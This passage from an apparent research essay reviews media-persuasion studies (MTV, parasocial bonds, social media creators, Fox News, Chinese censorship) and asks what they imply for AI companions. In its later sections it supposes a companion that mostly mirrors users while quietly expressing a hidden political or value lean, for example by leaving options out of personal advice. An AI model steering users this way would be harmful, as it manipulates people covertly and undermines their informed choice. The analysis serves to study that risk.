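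MTV was already available nationally, so Kearney and Levine used differences in viewing across 205 local television markets. The show's own ratings would have been misleading, because teenagers who were already worried about pregnancy may have been more eager to watch it. They therefore predicted its audience from how much MTV young people in each market had watched the year before. Births fell more after June 2009 in the markets where MTV had been more popular.

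This method works only if births in both kinds of market would have changed at the same rate without the show. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If births had been falling faster since 2006 in markets where MTV was popular, for example, they would have kept falling faster there after 2009 even without the show.

In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016) checked the assumption with placebo tests, which apply the same method to a date when nothing happened. Some of the tests on years before the show existed still produced an "effect".

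In *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, a response that shares the critique's main title, Kearney and Levine (2016) pointed out that the critics had reproduced every result in the original study. They accepted that a placebo test on data from 2002 to 2007 gave a false effect, but argued that births had followed an existing trend in those years, whereas the trend visibly broke in 2009. They also ran a placebo test within their own study period, using the beginning of 2008 as a false start date for the show. The estimate was −1.3, which was not significant, compared with −3.6 for the real date.

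That test could not rule out a false effect as large as the one Kearney and Levine attributed to the show. Its standard error was 1.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4.6 to 2.0, which includes their estimate of −3.6.

In a revised critique, *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2018), Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner argued that the problem likely arose because markets with different populations were likely to follow different trends whatever was on television. Black women made up 7.6% of the female population in the quarter of markets that watched MTV least and 20.3% in the quarter that watched it most. From 2005 to 2010, teenage births fell by 1.9% a year among white Americans, 2.9% among black Americans and 6.3% among Hispanic Americans. When the critics let each market's trend depend on its ethnic makeup and unemployment rate in 2005, the estimated effect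 shrank to about a tenth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. When they allowed for ethnic makeup alone, the effect shrank to about a third of its original size and was also not significant.

Kearney and Levine's original results also gave reason for caution, because they found no effect among black and Hispanic teenagers, who watched the show at least as much as white teenagers did. The social media evidence has weakened too. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant* that the link between the show and online activity was insignificant or negative once they included weeks without new episodes. Kearney and Levine have posted a reply to the 2018 critique. The show may have put some teenagers off pregnancy, but the 4.3% figure depends so heavily on assumptions about trends that it is hard to have much confidence in it.

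A study of AI companions could easily repeat this mistake. Because chatbots are now available in every region, a researcher might compare towns where people already spent a lot of time on their phones with towns where they didn't. Those towns would differ in age, education and religion, and their values may have been moving apart for years. The Brazilian and Indian studies are more credible because television reached different places at different times. Jaeger and colleagues draw the same contrast between these two studies and the MTV study.

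### Changed norms and changed convictions

Television can also alter behaviour by changing what people think is normal. Psychologists distinguish norms, which are what a person thinks others do or approve of, from the person's own convictions about what is right. A young man may see nothing wrong with marrying outside his ethnic group but expect his neighbours to object. If a programme persuades him that they wouldn't mind, he may propose to a woman he would otherwise have given up on, even though his convictions haven't changed. Values are closer to convictions, so a shift in norms can transform how a community behaves without changing its values.

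The natural experiments can't separate a change in what people wanted from a change in what they thought was expected of them. Jensen and Oster admitted that cable might have taught Indian women which answers an interviewer wanted to hear, though they thought even this could be a step towards better treatment of women. Polite answers are a less likely explanation for the effects on births and school enrolment, but a family might send a daughter to school simply because it now seems usual.

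Elizabeth Levy Paluck distinguished norms from convictions in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), a year-long experiment in Rwanda, where hundreds of thousands had died in the 1994 genocide. She randomly assigned communities to listen to one of two radio soap operas. One was about two communities in conflict and carried messages against prejudice and violence, and the other was about health. Because both groups listened to a drama, any difference between them had to come from the content rather than from the activities that listening replaced.

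The drama about conflict did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it did change their behaviour and their perception of norms, including norms about marriage between groups and voicing disagreement. At the end, the communities had to decide how to look after a shared stereo and recordings of the programme. Those that had followed the health drama tended to leave this to a local official, while those that had followed the drama about conflict were more willing to argue about it and manage the equipment together.

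Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera got a different result in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (2019). They randomly assigned young people in urban Nigeria to watch either *MTV Shuga*, a drama written to teach viewers about HIV, or a series with no educational aim. *Shuga* improved knowledge and attitudes, and eight months later its viewers were twice as likely to get tested for HIV. The researchers also varied the social messages viewers received and the people they watched with. Neither made a significant difference, so there was no sign that viewers changed mainly to fit in. The effects were stronger among viewers who felt more involved in the story.

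The difference may exist because an HIV test is a private decision, whereas people marry and contradict officials in front of their neighbours, but two studies aren't enough to establish this. If it is right, companions would be more likely to work as *Shuga* did. A listener in Rwanda knew that others had heard the same drama, but someone talking to a companion alone learns nothing about what the neighbours now think. A user who takes the companion's opinions as typical of other people's would be an exception.

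In both experiments, researchers arranged what participants heard or watched, so neither measured the effect of access. Both programmes were also designed to persuade. An AI companion that someone downloads for company is more like a novela, which people choose to watch for entertainment.

### Changes that outsiders welcome

Brazilians chose to watch novelas, and Indian villagers chose to pay for cable. East Germans also had official channels, which were duller, and in a survey from the 1980s about two thirds of respondents in districts with western reception watched the western channels every day. Television still affected births, attitudes and spending, even though viewers were free to switch it off. They presumably tuned in for the stories, and probably few wanted advice on how many children to have.

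This refutes the selection argument only if the changes were unwelcome to the viewers. Many outsiders would welcome less tolerance of wife-beating and more girls in school, and some of the women affected surely did too. But none of these researchers reports asking viewers beforehand how they would like to change, or afterwards whether they were glad. A woman who stopped at two children may have felt freer, or may have later regretted it. Whether a change can be objectionable even if the person welcomes it is a separate question.

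The choice of outcomes also makes television's effects look better than they may have been. La Ferrara and colleagues, like Jensen and Oster, were interested in development policy, so they measured outcomes that governments and aid agencies hoped to improve. By contrast, Italians who grew up with Mediaset had lower test scores, which they and their parents are unlikely to have wanted.

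## Does a bond with a persona make people easier to influence?

*MTV Shuga* had stronger effects on Nigerian viewers who felt more involved in its story. Over months or years, viewers can also come to feel that they know a person on screen who doesn't know them. Researchers call this lasting one-sided bond a parasocial relationship. People use AI companions largely for a bond, so it matters a great deal whether bonds make people easier to influence. The evidence suggests that they make people somewhat easier to influence, but hardly any of it separates the effect of the bond from the effects of everything else about the persona.

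Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial relationships in 1956, writing that radio, television and films "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer" (quoted in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis*, Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes, 2005). That paper reviews studies in which people described television personalities much as they described neighbours and friends, and reacted to the imagined loss of a favourite character much as they would to a break-up.

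These bonds do not seem to be mainly a substitute for friends. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled four decades of research and found no significant link between social deficiencies and parasocial relationships. People with stronger parasocial relationships tended to be more persuaded, but the study found no difference in persuasion between these lasting relationships and parasocial interaction, the feeling of contact someone has while watching. If the same were true of AI, a companion someone has used for five years might be no more persuasive than a charming one they have just met.

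Most of this research is correlational, and the correlations are hard to interpret because of how researchers usually measure a bond. They ask people, for example, whether their favourite TV personality is like an old friend. Schiappa and colleagues report that such questions mostly measure how much people like the personality and how similar they feel. In five studies with 614 people, parasocial contact correlated at 0.48 with perceived similarity. People feel similar to someone they agree with, so a viewer who already shares a presenter's opinions will score high on both the bond and agreement, even if the presenter has never changed the viewer's mind.

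### How a bond could change someone's mind

Suppose a man has watched the same cook's videos most evenings for two years. One night the cook mentions a friend who could not afford her insulin and says the government should cap the price. The man would have skipped a politician who said this, but he hears it from the cook because of the bond he feels. He may then believe it because he trusts the cook, who has no obvious reason to mislead him. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *How social media creators shape mass politics* that followers accept information from creators they feel close to with little scrutiny, and that humour and personal anecdotes lower their resistance further.

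The story itself may also affect him. While he is wondering what happened to the friend, he is not thinking of objections, such as what a price cap might do to drug research. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation" and raising objections "counter-arguing". He might also identify with the friend, which means seeing the situation from her position and wanting what she wants. Identification differs from a parasocial bond because a viewer can take a character's point of view without feeling any friendship for them.

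Most of these processes change beliefs or attitudes, such as the man's view of a price cap. Identification comes closest to changing his values because he is trying out someone else's goals, but he may drop them when the video ends.

### Meeting people through a screen

A persona can also introduce viewers to a kind of person they have never met. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that prejudice falls when members of different groups get to know each other under good conditions, such as equal status and shared goals. Schiappa and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of over 700 samples in which contact and prejudice had an average correlation of −0.21, a modest link that explains about 4% of the variation in prejudice.

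Schiappa and colleagues proposed that contact through television could work the same way. Someone who dislikes gay men but comes to like a gay character has conflicting feelings, and can resolve them by changing their view of gay men in general. For this to happen, they need to see enough of the character to form a distinct and positive impression.

The best of their three tests used *Queer Eye for the Straight Guy*, in which five gay men make over a straight man's clothes and home. They randomly assigned 160 students to answer questions about gay men either before or after watching three episodes. Half the students had also answered the questions at least two weeks earlier, which let the researchers check that answering twice didn't alter the results. Among those who answered only once, students who had just seen the show averaged 55.9 on a scale from 10 to 70, where higher scores mean less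 prejudice. Those who hadn't yet seen it averaged 48.7. The difference is about half a standard deviation, but nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the day.

It is less clear that the bond was responsible. Students who liked the presenters more, or felt more similar to them, changed more, with correlations of about 0.3. In another experiment, a comedy show by Eddie Izzard, who performed in women's clothes, reduced students' prejudice against transvestites. Liking Izzard did not significantly predict how much a student changed, but only about 30 students watched the show, too few to detect a correlation of 0.3 reliably. Yao, Ellithorpe and Myer (2023) later showed 241 people either a newer version of *Queer Eye* or Marie Kondo's tidying programme. Social attraction, roughly the feeling that the person could be a friend, was the only reaction they tested that significantly explained the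 effect on attitudes.

A persona may also have most influence on subjects where the viewer has little experience to compare it with. After *Queer Eye*, students with no close gay friends improved by 6.6 points and the rest by 4.1, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But Schiappa and colleagues found no such pattern in a test with the drama *Six Feet Under*.

### Five creators for five months

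Laboratory experiments are too short for a relationship to develop. Chmel and colleagues therefore recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and encouraged most of them to follow five new creators from August to December 2024. An algorithm matched the five to each person's tastes, choosing from one of three groups of 20 creators.

The political creators covered news from a progressive and often partisan standpoint, and 77% of their videos were political. The mostly apolitical creators made videos about topics such as food, fashion and celebrities. Through a fellowship, the Better Internet Initiative also paid them to make about ten videos each on climate, democracy, the economy or health. These videos had a liberal message but did not support a party. Overall, about 20% of this group's videos were political. The non-political creators served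 as a placebo. Two other groups of participants followed nobody new, and one of them received the Initiative's messages by text and email every two weeks. Managers of the Initiative helped design the experiment, but only the academics had access to the data.

Some participants received only a recommendation, and others were paid a dollar for each creator they followed. A third group could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. The recommendation and the dollar payment increased viewing only about 30% as much as the quizzes did, so the researchers' main results cover the quiz groups, which began with about 360 people each. People in the quiz groups reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than people who had followed nobody new.

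These results don't measure the effect of access, because the researchers were paying people to keep watching. Participants watched over nine times as much of their creators' YouTube content in weeks when a quiz was open, seemingly more to prepare for the quiz than because they felt attached to the creators. However, they continued to watch after the payments ended. Chmel and colleagues suggest that creators may have more influence on people who choose to follow them, because their bonds are stronger, but those people may also already agree with the creator, which would leave less to change.

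The table shows the main differences, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more liberal. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level in the researchers' one-sided tests.

| Outcome | Mostly apolitical creators vs nobody new | Political creators vs nobody new | Mostly apolitical vs non-political creators | Political vs non-political creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy views, late October | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15* | 0.12* |
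| Policy views, January | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Donations, January | 0.21* | 0.15* | 0.19* | 0.13* |

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The October results depend heavily on the comparison group, because people who followed non-political creators had moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the right of people who followed nobody new. That difference was only marginally significant, but it accounts for about two thirds of the 0.15 gap and four fifths of the 0.12 gap.

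Chmel and colleagues think this happened because these participants were spending more time on social media, about 13% more by January. The sample leaned Democratic, while the videos that participants watched on YouTube were politically balanced on average, so extra viewing would have exposed them to views to the right of their own. Conservative videos may also have been more persuasive during that campaign. Comparing progressive creators with non-political ones isolates the effect of what the progressive creators said, since both groups had the same encouragement to spend time on social media. The total effect of starting to follow progressive creators is measured by comparison with following nobody new, and on policy views that effect was close to zero.

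By January the gap in policy views between people who followed progressive creators and those who followed non-political ones had closed. Most of the change came from the non-political group, which had moved back from the right. The progressive creators' followers had barely moved relative to people who followed nobody new, so the closed gap doesn't show that those creators' influence had faded.

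The donations are stronger evidence. In January each participant could divide $100 among up to two of ten organisations, and the researchers paid out 50 of these choices at random. Among people who followed nobody new, 61% gave to a liberal cause. The share was 13 points higher among those who followed the mostly apolitical creators and about 8 points higher among those who followed the political ones. The non-political creators had almost no effect on the balance between liberal and conservative causes. The donation result held up well when the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, unlike the results for attitudes, where they estimate up to a 30% chance of a false positive.

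It's unclear why people's donations changed when their stated views did not. Chmel and colleagues suggest that their policy questions were too complex to detect a lasting shift. The extra money went mainly to groups working on democracy and the economy rather than climate, which the creators discussed least. This suggests that people were responding to what they had heard, but it does not show that they had come to want a different kind of society.

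The experiment did not measure values directly. The closest measure was agreement with broad statements, such as that major social problems require collective action. In October, people who followed progressive creators agreed more than the non-political group did, by 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But compared with people who received nothing, people who got the texts and emails shifted about as much as those who followed creators, so that change evidently did not require a bond. The mostly apolitical creators had a significantly larger effect on donations than the messages did, though reading a list of bullet points also takes much less attention than watching a set of videos and taking a quiz.

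The political creators had more effect on party preferences. Their followers became slightly less favourable to the Republican Party and were 6 percentage points more likely than the non-political group to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. The researchers are cautious about the Harris result because they found no similar effect on House or Senate votes. Neither kind of progressive creator made people more likely to vote or protest.

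### Do creators persuade more when they rarely discuss politics?

Participants watched similar numbers of videos from the political and mostly apolitical creators, and their policy views and donations changed by similar amounts. The political creators' videos were about four times as likely to be political, so Chmel and colleagues infer that the mostly apolitical creators were more persuasive per political video. They attribute this to trust. Participants rated the mostly apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and persuasion was greatest among people who felt most connected to their creators.

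It is plausible that a bond with a persona makes people easier to influence, but this is hard to establish from the experiment. Dividing the effect by the number of videos assumes that the fortieth political video matters as much as the first, when a few videos may produce most of the effect. The main policy questions also covered the same four subjects as the Initiative's videos, which gave the mostly apolitical creators an advantage. Participants may also have come to trust a creator because they had started to agree with them.

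Other experiments also leave the role of the bond uncertain. Merz and von Sikorski (2025), in *Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions*, studied 2,960 people and found that influencers' messages worked particularly well on followers with strong parasocial ties, though those followers may have been more sympathetic to begin with. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, had over 8,500 Americans use a copy of TikTok for four minutes. Videos by pro-China influencers made them more favourable to China, while videos from Chinese state media made them less favourable. Few people form a relationship in four minutes, so the influencers' style or upbeat content must have been enough.

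Watching political influencers does not always change people's attitudes. In a month-long field experiment at a large American public university, influencers' TikTok videos increased students' negative emotions but seemingly had no effect on their political attitudes (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026, *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*). Trust had less time to build than in the five-month study, and a study of students at one university could easily miss an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

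Creators can also lose their followers' trust by using it to persuade them. *Unexpected Voices* (2026) analysed millions of Instagram posts and comments from chefs before and after the Israel–Hamas war began. Chefs with a personal connection to the conflict added political commentary to their cooking posts. Total engagement rose, but loyal followers withdrew, even those on the same political side, and they withdrew more as the posts became more political. This supports the exit argument, since people noticed something they had not signed up for and reacted. It also suggests that creators who rarely discuss politics may stop being persuasive if they discuss it often.

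### A persona that answers back

An AI companion replies to the user and remembers them, so the relationship is not strictly parasocial. Some users become strongly attached to their companions, and if feeling known makes people more trusting, companions have an advantage over any creator.

A companion's ability to reply could reduce or increase counter-arguing. A viewer who doubts the cook's point about insulin gets no answer, so the doubt may persist, whereas a companion can respond to that exact doubt. But a conversation also gives the user room to raise objections that a good story would have kept out of mind, and the user can ask for the case against a price cap. Experiments on persuasion by chatbots are better evidence on this question than any research on television.

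A companion can also adapt to seem similar to the user, which should strengthen the bond. But if it does this by mirroring the user's opinions, it will mostly persuade them of what they already think. The more worrying case is a companion that agrees with the user about nearly everything and only occasionally expresses the model's lean. It would resemble the mostly apolitical creators, whose followers heard about politics between recipes and celebrity news. The lean could also be much harder to notice than a chef's sudden posts about a war, because it might appear only as a slight emphasis in advice about a job or a marriage.

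Parasocial contact probably carries over less well to AI companions. Liking a companion may improve someone's opinion of AI, but the companion does not belong to a human group. A companion playing a character from a human group might change how the user sees that group, since the characters in *Six Feet Under* were fictional too. But users can usually choose or edit the character, so they may never meet one who challenges their expectations.

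Creators' followers also read each other's comments, which can make an opinion seem normal. The chefs' followers could all see the same posts, but a companion's user has no fellow fans who could point out that the companion has changed.

A creator is also a person with a history and visible interests, which followers can take into account. A companion's opinions come from its training and its developer's instructions, which users mostly cannot see. Some users may discount its views because no one has lived by them, while others may trust it more because it seems to have nothing to gain. Research on creators cannot show which reaction is more common.

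Researchers can randomly assign people to a relationship-seeking or a neutral version of an AI companion, keep the arguments the same, and measure how much the bond adds to the companion's influence. This experiment was impractical with television, because a researcher cannot easily show half of a presenter's audience a warm version of the presenter and the other half a cold one, with the same opinions in both.

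## Does choosing what to watch protect the viewer?

News is a fair test of the selection argument because viewers can often tell which side a news programme favours. Someone watching a variety show on Mediaset in 1984 had no such warning. Studies of news suggest that choice protects a population fairly well, mostly because so many people watch something else. It gives much less protection to those who do tune in, and small changes in convenience or price can alter what people choose.

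Selective exposure is the tendency to seek out material that fits one's existing views. Viewers who do this can still be influenced by what they watch. A conservative who watches only conservative news will rarely hear an argument that could make them more liberal, but the channel could still make them more conservative.

### Italian viewers who changed channel

Italian governments have long had influence over the state broadcaster, RAI. When the centre-right took over from the centre-left in 2001, RAI's news moved to the right. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, found that viewers responded by changing which news programmes they watched. Some left-leaning viewers, for example, switched to a public channel that the left still controlled. This switching offset only part of the effect that the change in content had on the overall slant of the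 news people watched.

Viewers had nearly ideal conditions for choosing what to watch, because everyone knew that the government had changed and they could switch to the alternative by pressing one button. Those who stayed may not have noticed the new slant, or may have liked the programme more than they disliked its politics.

Italians did not always avoid a slant they knew about, either. For ten years between 1994 and 2011, Berlusconi controlled six of the seven national channels, and this was no secret. From 2008 onwards, different areas had to switch from analogue to digital television at different dates. The switch gave viewers ten times as many free channels, and Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) found that it cut the vote share of Berlusconi's coalition by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Viewers already knew who controlled the old channels, so the more likely explanation is that they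 now had many others to watch.

### What happens when people can turn away

In most laboratory experiments on television, participants have to watch whatever the researcher shows them. Arceneaux and Johnson, in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), ran experiments in which some participants could choose. In one, college students could use a remote control to pick from a range of programmes. Partisan news had less influence when people were free to watch something else.

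Arceneaux and Johnson give two reasons why choosing what to watch limits the influence of partisan news. First, many people switch to entertainment, so fewer see the news. In real life, the four most popular partisan news programmes drew only 3% of the people watching television. Second, the people who stay, unlike those who leave, already hold polarised views, and the partisan programmes they choose do little to change them.

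These reasons imply very different things for someone who does watch. Suppose 20% of people would choose to watch a programme that changes people's views on some policy. The table gives three invented cases, with effects in points on an opinion scale.

| Who can the programme influence? | Effect on the 20% who would choose it | Effect on the 80% who would not | Average if everyone has to watch | Average if people choose |
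|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who would avoid it | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Only people who would choose it | 20 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |

An experiment that made everyone watch would find an average effect of 4 points in all three cases. Letting people choose removes the whole effect if only those who avoid watching can be influenced, and none of it if only those who choose to watch can be.

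If the programme influences everyone equally but only a fifth of people choose to watch it, the average effect falls from 4 points to 0.8, even though each viewer changes as much as before. A smaller average effect under free choice therefore doesn't show that people who choose the programme resist persuasion. To test this, researchers need to know what each person would have chosen and then show some of them something different.

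### Recording the choice before overriding it

*Persuading the Enemy* (2019), by De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, reports an experiment with 7,298 Americans. The researchers first asked participants whether they would choose to read an article from Fox News, the liberal channel MSNBC or the Food Network. Participants then answered background questions and did unrelated tasks, so that their first answer would be less likely to influence what came next. Finally, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to choose among the three articles and the other half to receive one at random.

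The Fox and MSNBC articles covered the effects of legalising marijuana and were nearly identical, except that Fox's opposed legalisation and MSNBC's supported it. The Food Network articles gave advice such as how to save money on groceries. Everyone then answered ten questions about marijuana and drugs. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers are more conservative.

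This design gives a separate estimate for each kind of reader. For example, among people who would have chosen the Food Network, some were randomly assigned to read the Fox article and others to read MSNBC's. The difference between the two groups' answers measures how much partisan news affects people who would normally avoid it.

People who were free to choose tended to pick the channel that matched their party. Fox was chosen by 61% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats, and MSNBC by 45% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans. Those who chose Fox scored 0.16 higher than those who chose MSNBC, a large gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

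Among people who had no choice, reading Fox's article instead of MSNBC's had these effects:

| What the person would have chosen | Shift in the conservative direction |
|---|---|
| Food Network | 0.04 |
| Fox News | 0.035 |
| MSNBC | 0.018 (not significant) |

These results look most like the case in which a programme influences everyone equally. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that people who prefer entertainment are the most open to influence, but their shift was barely larger than that of people who prefer Fox. More importantly, people who would have chosen Fox ended up more conservative after reading its article than they would have been after reading MSNBC's. The researchers estimate that if Fox and MSNBC readers had swapped articles, the gap between them would have shrunk from 0.16 to 0.10.

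The estimates are fragile because people did not always choose what they had said they would. Between 16% and 19% of those who were free to choose picked a different article from the one they had named earlier in the same survey. People who say they would choose Fox may therefore differ from people who actually choose it. If the average opinions of the two groups differed by even 0.01, the researchers could no longer rule out an effect of zero. However, they found similar patterns for three other political topics, which makes a chance result less likely.

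The experiment also offered far fewer alternatives than real life. In a trial run with several entertainment articles, such a large majority chose entertainment that the researchers would have needed a much bigger sample to study the rest. This fits Arceneaux and Johnson's finding that choice shrinks the audience. In Neuroscience News' *Does cable news shape your views?*, Arceneaux says that having many news options may still weaken partisan media's influence on people who follow politics.

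Views on marijuana policy are also very different from values. Most of the questions concerned beliefs, such as whether marijuana increases violent crime, or attitudes to particular laws. One question was whether using marijuana is morally wrong, which is still a judgement about a single practice. Participants also read just one article and answered immediately.

### A lower channel number

The selection argument depends on people's choices reflecting what they want. American cable television provided a way to check whether they do, because the number a cable company gave a channel affected how many people watched it.

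Fox News launched in the mid-1990s, and cable companies added it at different times. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used the staggered rollout in a 2007 study to compare the 2000 election results in places with and without the channel. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places counted in the 2007 study as lacking Fox News actually had it. With better data, the estimated gain for Republicans is 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points.

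Almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News by 2002, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared places where it had different channel numbers. Older and more popular channels tend to have low numbers, and when a programme ends, viewers often switch to a channel near the one they were watching. Fox News therefore gets more viewers at number 25 than at number 65. Its number in each place depended largely on when the local cable company had upgraded its equipment and which other channels it was adding at the time.

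Moving Fox News about 14 places (one standard deviation) closer to the top of the channel list increased viewing by roughly 2.5 minutes per household per week. This raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. The 2.5 minutes is an average over all households, so a few people may have watched for hours more while most didn't change their viewing.

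Two checks suggest that cable companies did not give Fox News better channel positions in conservative areas. Its position did not predict how counties had voted in 1996, before the channel had spread. Nor did it predict Fox News viewing among local satellite subscribers, whose channel list was the same nationwide. The estimated effect on votes is similar in size but less certain when the comparison is limited to places within the same county.

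Someone deliberately avoiding conservative news would not start watching Fox News because it had moved from channel 65 to channel 25. The people who did start presumably had no strong feelings about the network, and watching it still affected how some of them voted. Choice offers little protection to people like this, because they choose largely by convenience.

Strong preferences can cause a different problem by making a channel's influence stronger. A conservative who watches Fox News may become more conservative, and so find the channel more appealing and watch more of it. Martin and Yurukoglu built a model of this feedback loop and estimated that cable news could account for a rise in polarisation about as large as the one surveys recorded among Americans in the 2000s. That rise was fairly small, but in the model it depended on viewers' taste for news that agreed with them.

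They also estimated that Fox News would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant. If so, the channel did not have to give viewers the slant they wanted, even though they were free to stop watching. Both results depend on the model's assumptions about how viewing changes people's politics, so they are less certain than the finding about channel numbers.

### Paying people to look elsewhere

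If people avoid a source because they don't want its influence, a small payment should not change their habits for long. Two experiments tested this, with opposite results.

China blocks many foreign news sites, including *The New York Times*, but in 2015 anyone could get round the block with software that cost at most $25 a month. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) followed about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing for 18 months. Nearly a fifth of the students already used such software. Chen and Yang gave two thirds of the others, chosen at random, free access to one of the best products.

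Only 53% of the students who received access and nothing else activated it, despite six reminders. The rest were not simply ignoring the researchers' messages, because 86% of the students who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Of the students who actively used the software, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. Chen and Yang doubt that fear of surveillance explains this, since most users browsed pornography at least once while knowing that the software logged their activity.

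The researchers also encouraged some students to read the news. For two months they sent newsletters about the blocked sites and how their coverage differed from China's, but the newsletters had almost no effect. For the next two months they paid students $2.50 for a correct answer in each of four quizzes. The answers were easy to find through the front page of the *Times*'s Chinese edition. Students with both the software and the encouragement then spent 5.6 minutes a week on the site. Over the 14 months after the payments stopped, they still spent 4.4 minutes a week more on it than students with access alone. About 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep the software at the end.

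Reading the *Times* also changed what the students thought. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University, reports that these students trusted China's government 21% less than those without access and were 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. Across all the measures, the encouragement and access moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

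Free access alone changed almost nobody, as the selection argument predicts. But Chen and Yang think the students had stayed away from the *Times* because they underestimated how much they would value it. They were not avoiding an influence they foresaw and objected to, and $10 in total was enough to change what they read for more than a year. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang concludes, "We need to tell people where to look." The newsletters did that and failed, so giving people a reason to look seems to matter more.

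The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla used a similar design to study people with much firmer habits. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* reports that Chen and Yang's study partly inspired theirs. Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 Americans who regularly watched Fox News and hardly ever watched its more liberal rival CNN. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022), these viewers watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans. In September 2020, the researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN and used quizzes to check that they did. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

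By the end of the month, their answers to some questions differed by 6 to 7 percentage points from those of viewers who had carried on as usual. They were more supportive of voting by mail, for instance, and less likely to believe that Joe Biden wanted to eliminate all police funding. Two months later, most of them had stopped watching CNN, and the differences had faded.

Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that people who accept money to watch a rival channel may be more open-minded than most Fox viewers, in a passage quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. The researchers also never asked participants to stop watching Fox, and some recorded its programmes for later. It is therefore hard to say how a typical Fox viewer would respond to a complete switch.

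Still, the participants had freely avoided CNN, and it influenced them once they watched it. Going back to Fox undid the change, so in one sense choosing what to watch protected them, but it also returned them to whatever influence Fox was having. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences don't want to watch the alternatives.

The Chinese students may have kept reading because they had found something new, whereas Fox viewers already had an opinion of CNN, which could have been wrong. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021) presents evidence that Democrats and Republicans judge the other side's media by inaccurate stereotypes, and that seeing coverage that contradicts those stereotypes can improve their view of it. People choose sources based on what they believe about them, and someone who avoids a source has little chance to correct a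 mistaken belief about it.

Broockman and Kalla also described what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports information that helps its side and leaves out information that doesn't. People who choose an openly partisan channel can hear a presenter's tone, but they can't easily notice a story that never appears, so part of the slant is hidden from them.

### Can users see which way a companion leans?

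Choosing protects people best when they can see a slant and alternatives are easily available. Some AI companions could meet the first condition. If a company advertised a companion as Christian or feminist, people could choose or avoid it as they do Fox News. The results for Fox readers in *Persuading the Enemy* suggest that people who chose such a companion might still move further in its direction, but they would at least know its slant.

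A model's lean is much harder to see when it isn't labelled. When RAI's news changed, every viewer saw the same bulletin, so journalists could measure how long each party's politicians spoke. A companion's advice is private. If the woman deciding whether to take a job in another city asks for her options, and the companion lists only three ways to arrange care for her father from a distance, she may not notice that it left out staying. Personalisation makes the lean even harder to detect, because a friend who asks the same question and gets a different answer can't tell whether the model leans or has adapted to each of them.

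Alternatives to an AI companion are easier to find than other television channels, because people can choose from many companions and chatbots or do something else with their evening. But leaving a companion may be harder than changing channel, because the user may lose years of saved conversations and may be held back by habit or attachment. Switching also helps only if the new companion leans towards different values.

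Choosing between topics may protect people more than choosing between companions. A user who never mentions politics may rarely hear a political opinion, which gives them more control than a television viewer has over a news bulletin. However, advice about a job or a divorce can express values without looking like an opinion. A reader who wanted recipes could pick the Food Network article and avoid the two partisan ones, but a companion offers recipes, jokes and marriage advice in the same conversation. People who use companions for entertainment may resemble the readers who preferred the Food Network, and those readers were at least as easy to influence as anyone else once they read partisan news.

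Arceneaux thinks social media could polarise some people by introducing them to news. Companions could do the same with values, by raising questions that users hadn't set out to discuss.

Many people may also use whichever chatbot comes with their phone or appears first in an app store. Nobody has shown that this matters as much for companions as channel numbers did for Fox News, but a preinstalled chatbot is easier to reach than a channel forty places down a list. If most people start with a chatbot this way, phone makers and developers will influence which way people's chatbots lean more than users do.

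Finally, dilution protects a population only while few people are exposed. The four leading partisan news programmes had an audience of 3%, whereas a third of the young people in Gallup's survey had used AI as a companion. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts viewers at a given moment and the second includes people who may have used a companion only occasionally. But if regular use becomes that common, choice will protect the population much less than it did with partisan news, even if nobody becomes easier to persuade.

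## Can talking with an AI change moral and political values?

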